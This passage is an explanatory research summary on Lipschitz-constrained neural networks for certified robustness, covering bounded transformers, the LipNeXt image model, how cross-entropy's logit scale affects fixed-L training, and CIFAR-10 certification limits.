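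Newhouse and colleagues modified a transformer's self-attention and residual connections so that its Lipschitz constant could be bounded, then constrained all the weight matrices throughout training. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained one. The constrained design could match the unconstrained accuracy only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

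Much of the 10²⁶⁴ bound's size comes from the method, which multiplies and adds bounds layer by layer. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the network with this bound and 148,480 in the unconstrained network. The constrained network's true sensitivity may therefore be modest. The experiment measures how much performance is lost by requiring a provable bound with this method, which may be far more than would be lost by requiring smoothness alone.

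LipNeXt does not use attention. Its overall layout comes from LiResNet, an earlier residual network with a controlled Lipschitz constant. It takes only one idea from recent transformer-like image models, which is that very simple operations can move information between positions. LipNeXt uses pixel shifts for this.

### The constraint or the loss?

The simplest evidence against the constraint is that clean accuracy for fixed L rises from 63.1% at L = 1 to 88.6% at L = 128. *LiST* argues that a rigid limit of 1 restricts what a network can express. If the true class probabilities change sharply between similar images, a network with a small L has to smooth out the change and remains underconfident.

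But a limit on L does not restrict which labels a classifier can give, because rescaling the logits changes L without changing any label. The fixed-L networks differ in accuracy because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, an image's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. If L is so small that m always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, this factor ranges from 0.62 to 0.38. Correctly classified images then influence training almost as much as misclassified ones, which enlarges the average margin but leaves many errors. If the values of m are 32 times as large, images classified correctly by a clear margin have practically no influence, and training concentrates on the errors. *LiST* credits Béthune and colleagues (2022) with using a temperature in the loss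 to control this trade-off while L stays at 1.

The distances between CIFAR-10 pictures also allow larger certified radii. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of the pictures are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest picture of another class. A function with a small Lipschitz constant could therefore certify a radius of 2.29 for those pictures, which is half that distance and 16 times the budget of 36/255. However, training might not find such a function, and the function might not label new pictures correctly.

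Constraining the layers is more restrictive than constraining the function, as the ReLU formula for |x| shows, and the layer constraint itself can lower accuracy. Better layers have reduced this loss. The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the ordinary 18-layer network in the *LiST* comparison, although LipNeXt is far larger and was trained with extra data.

In 2018, Huster and colleagues found that constrained networks underfitted even MNIST. Hu and colleagues have since reported a drop in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. When they trained LipNeXt without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.
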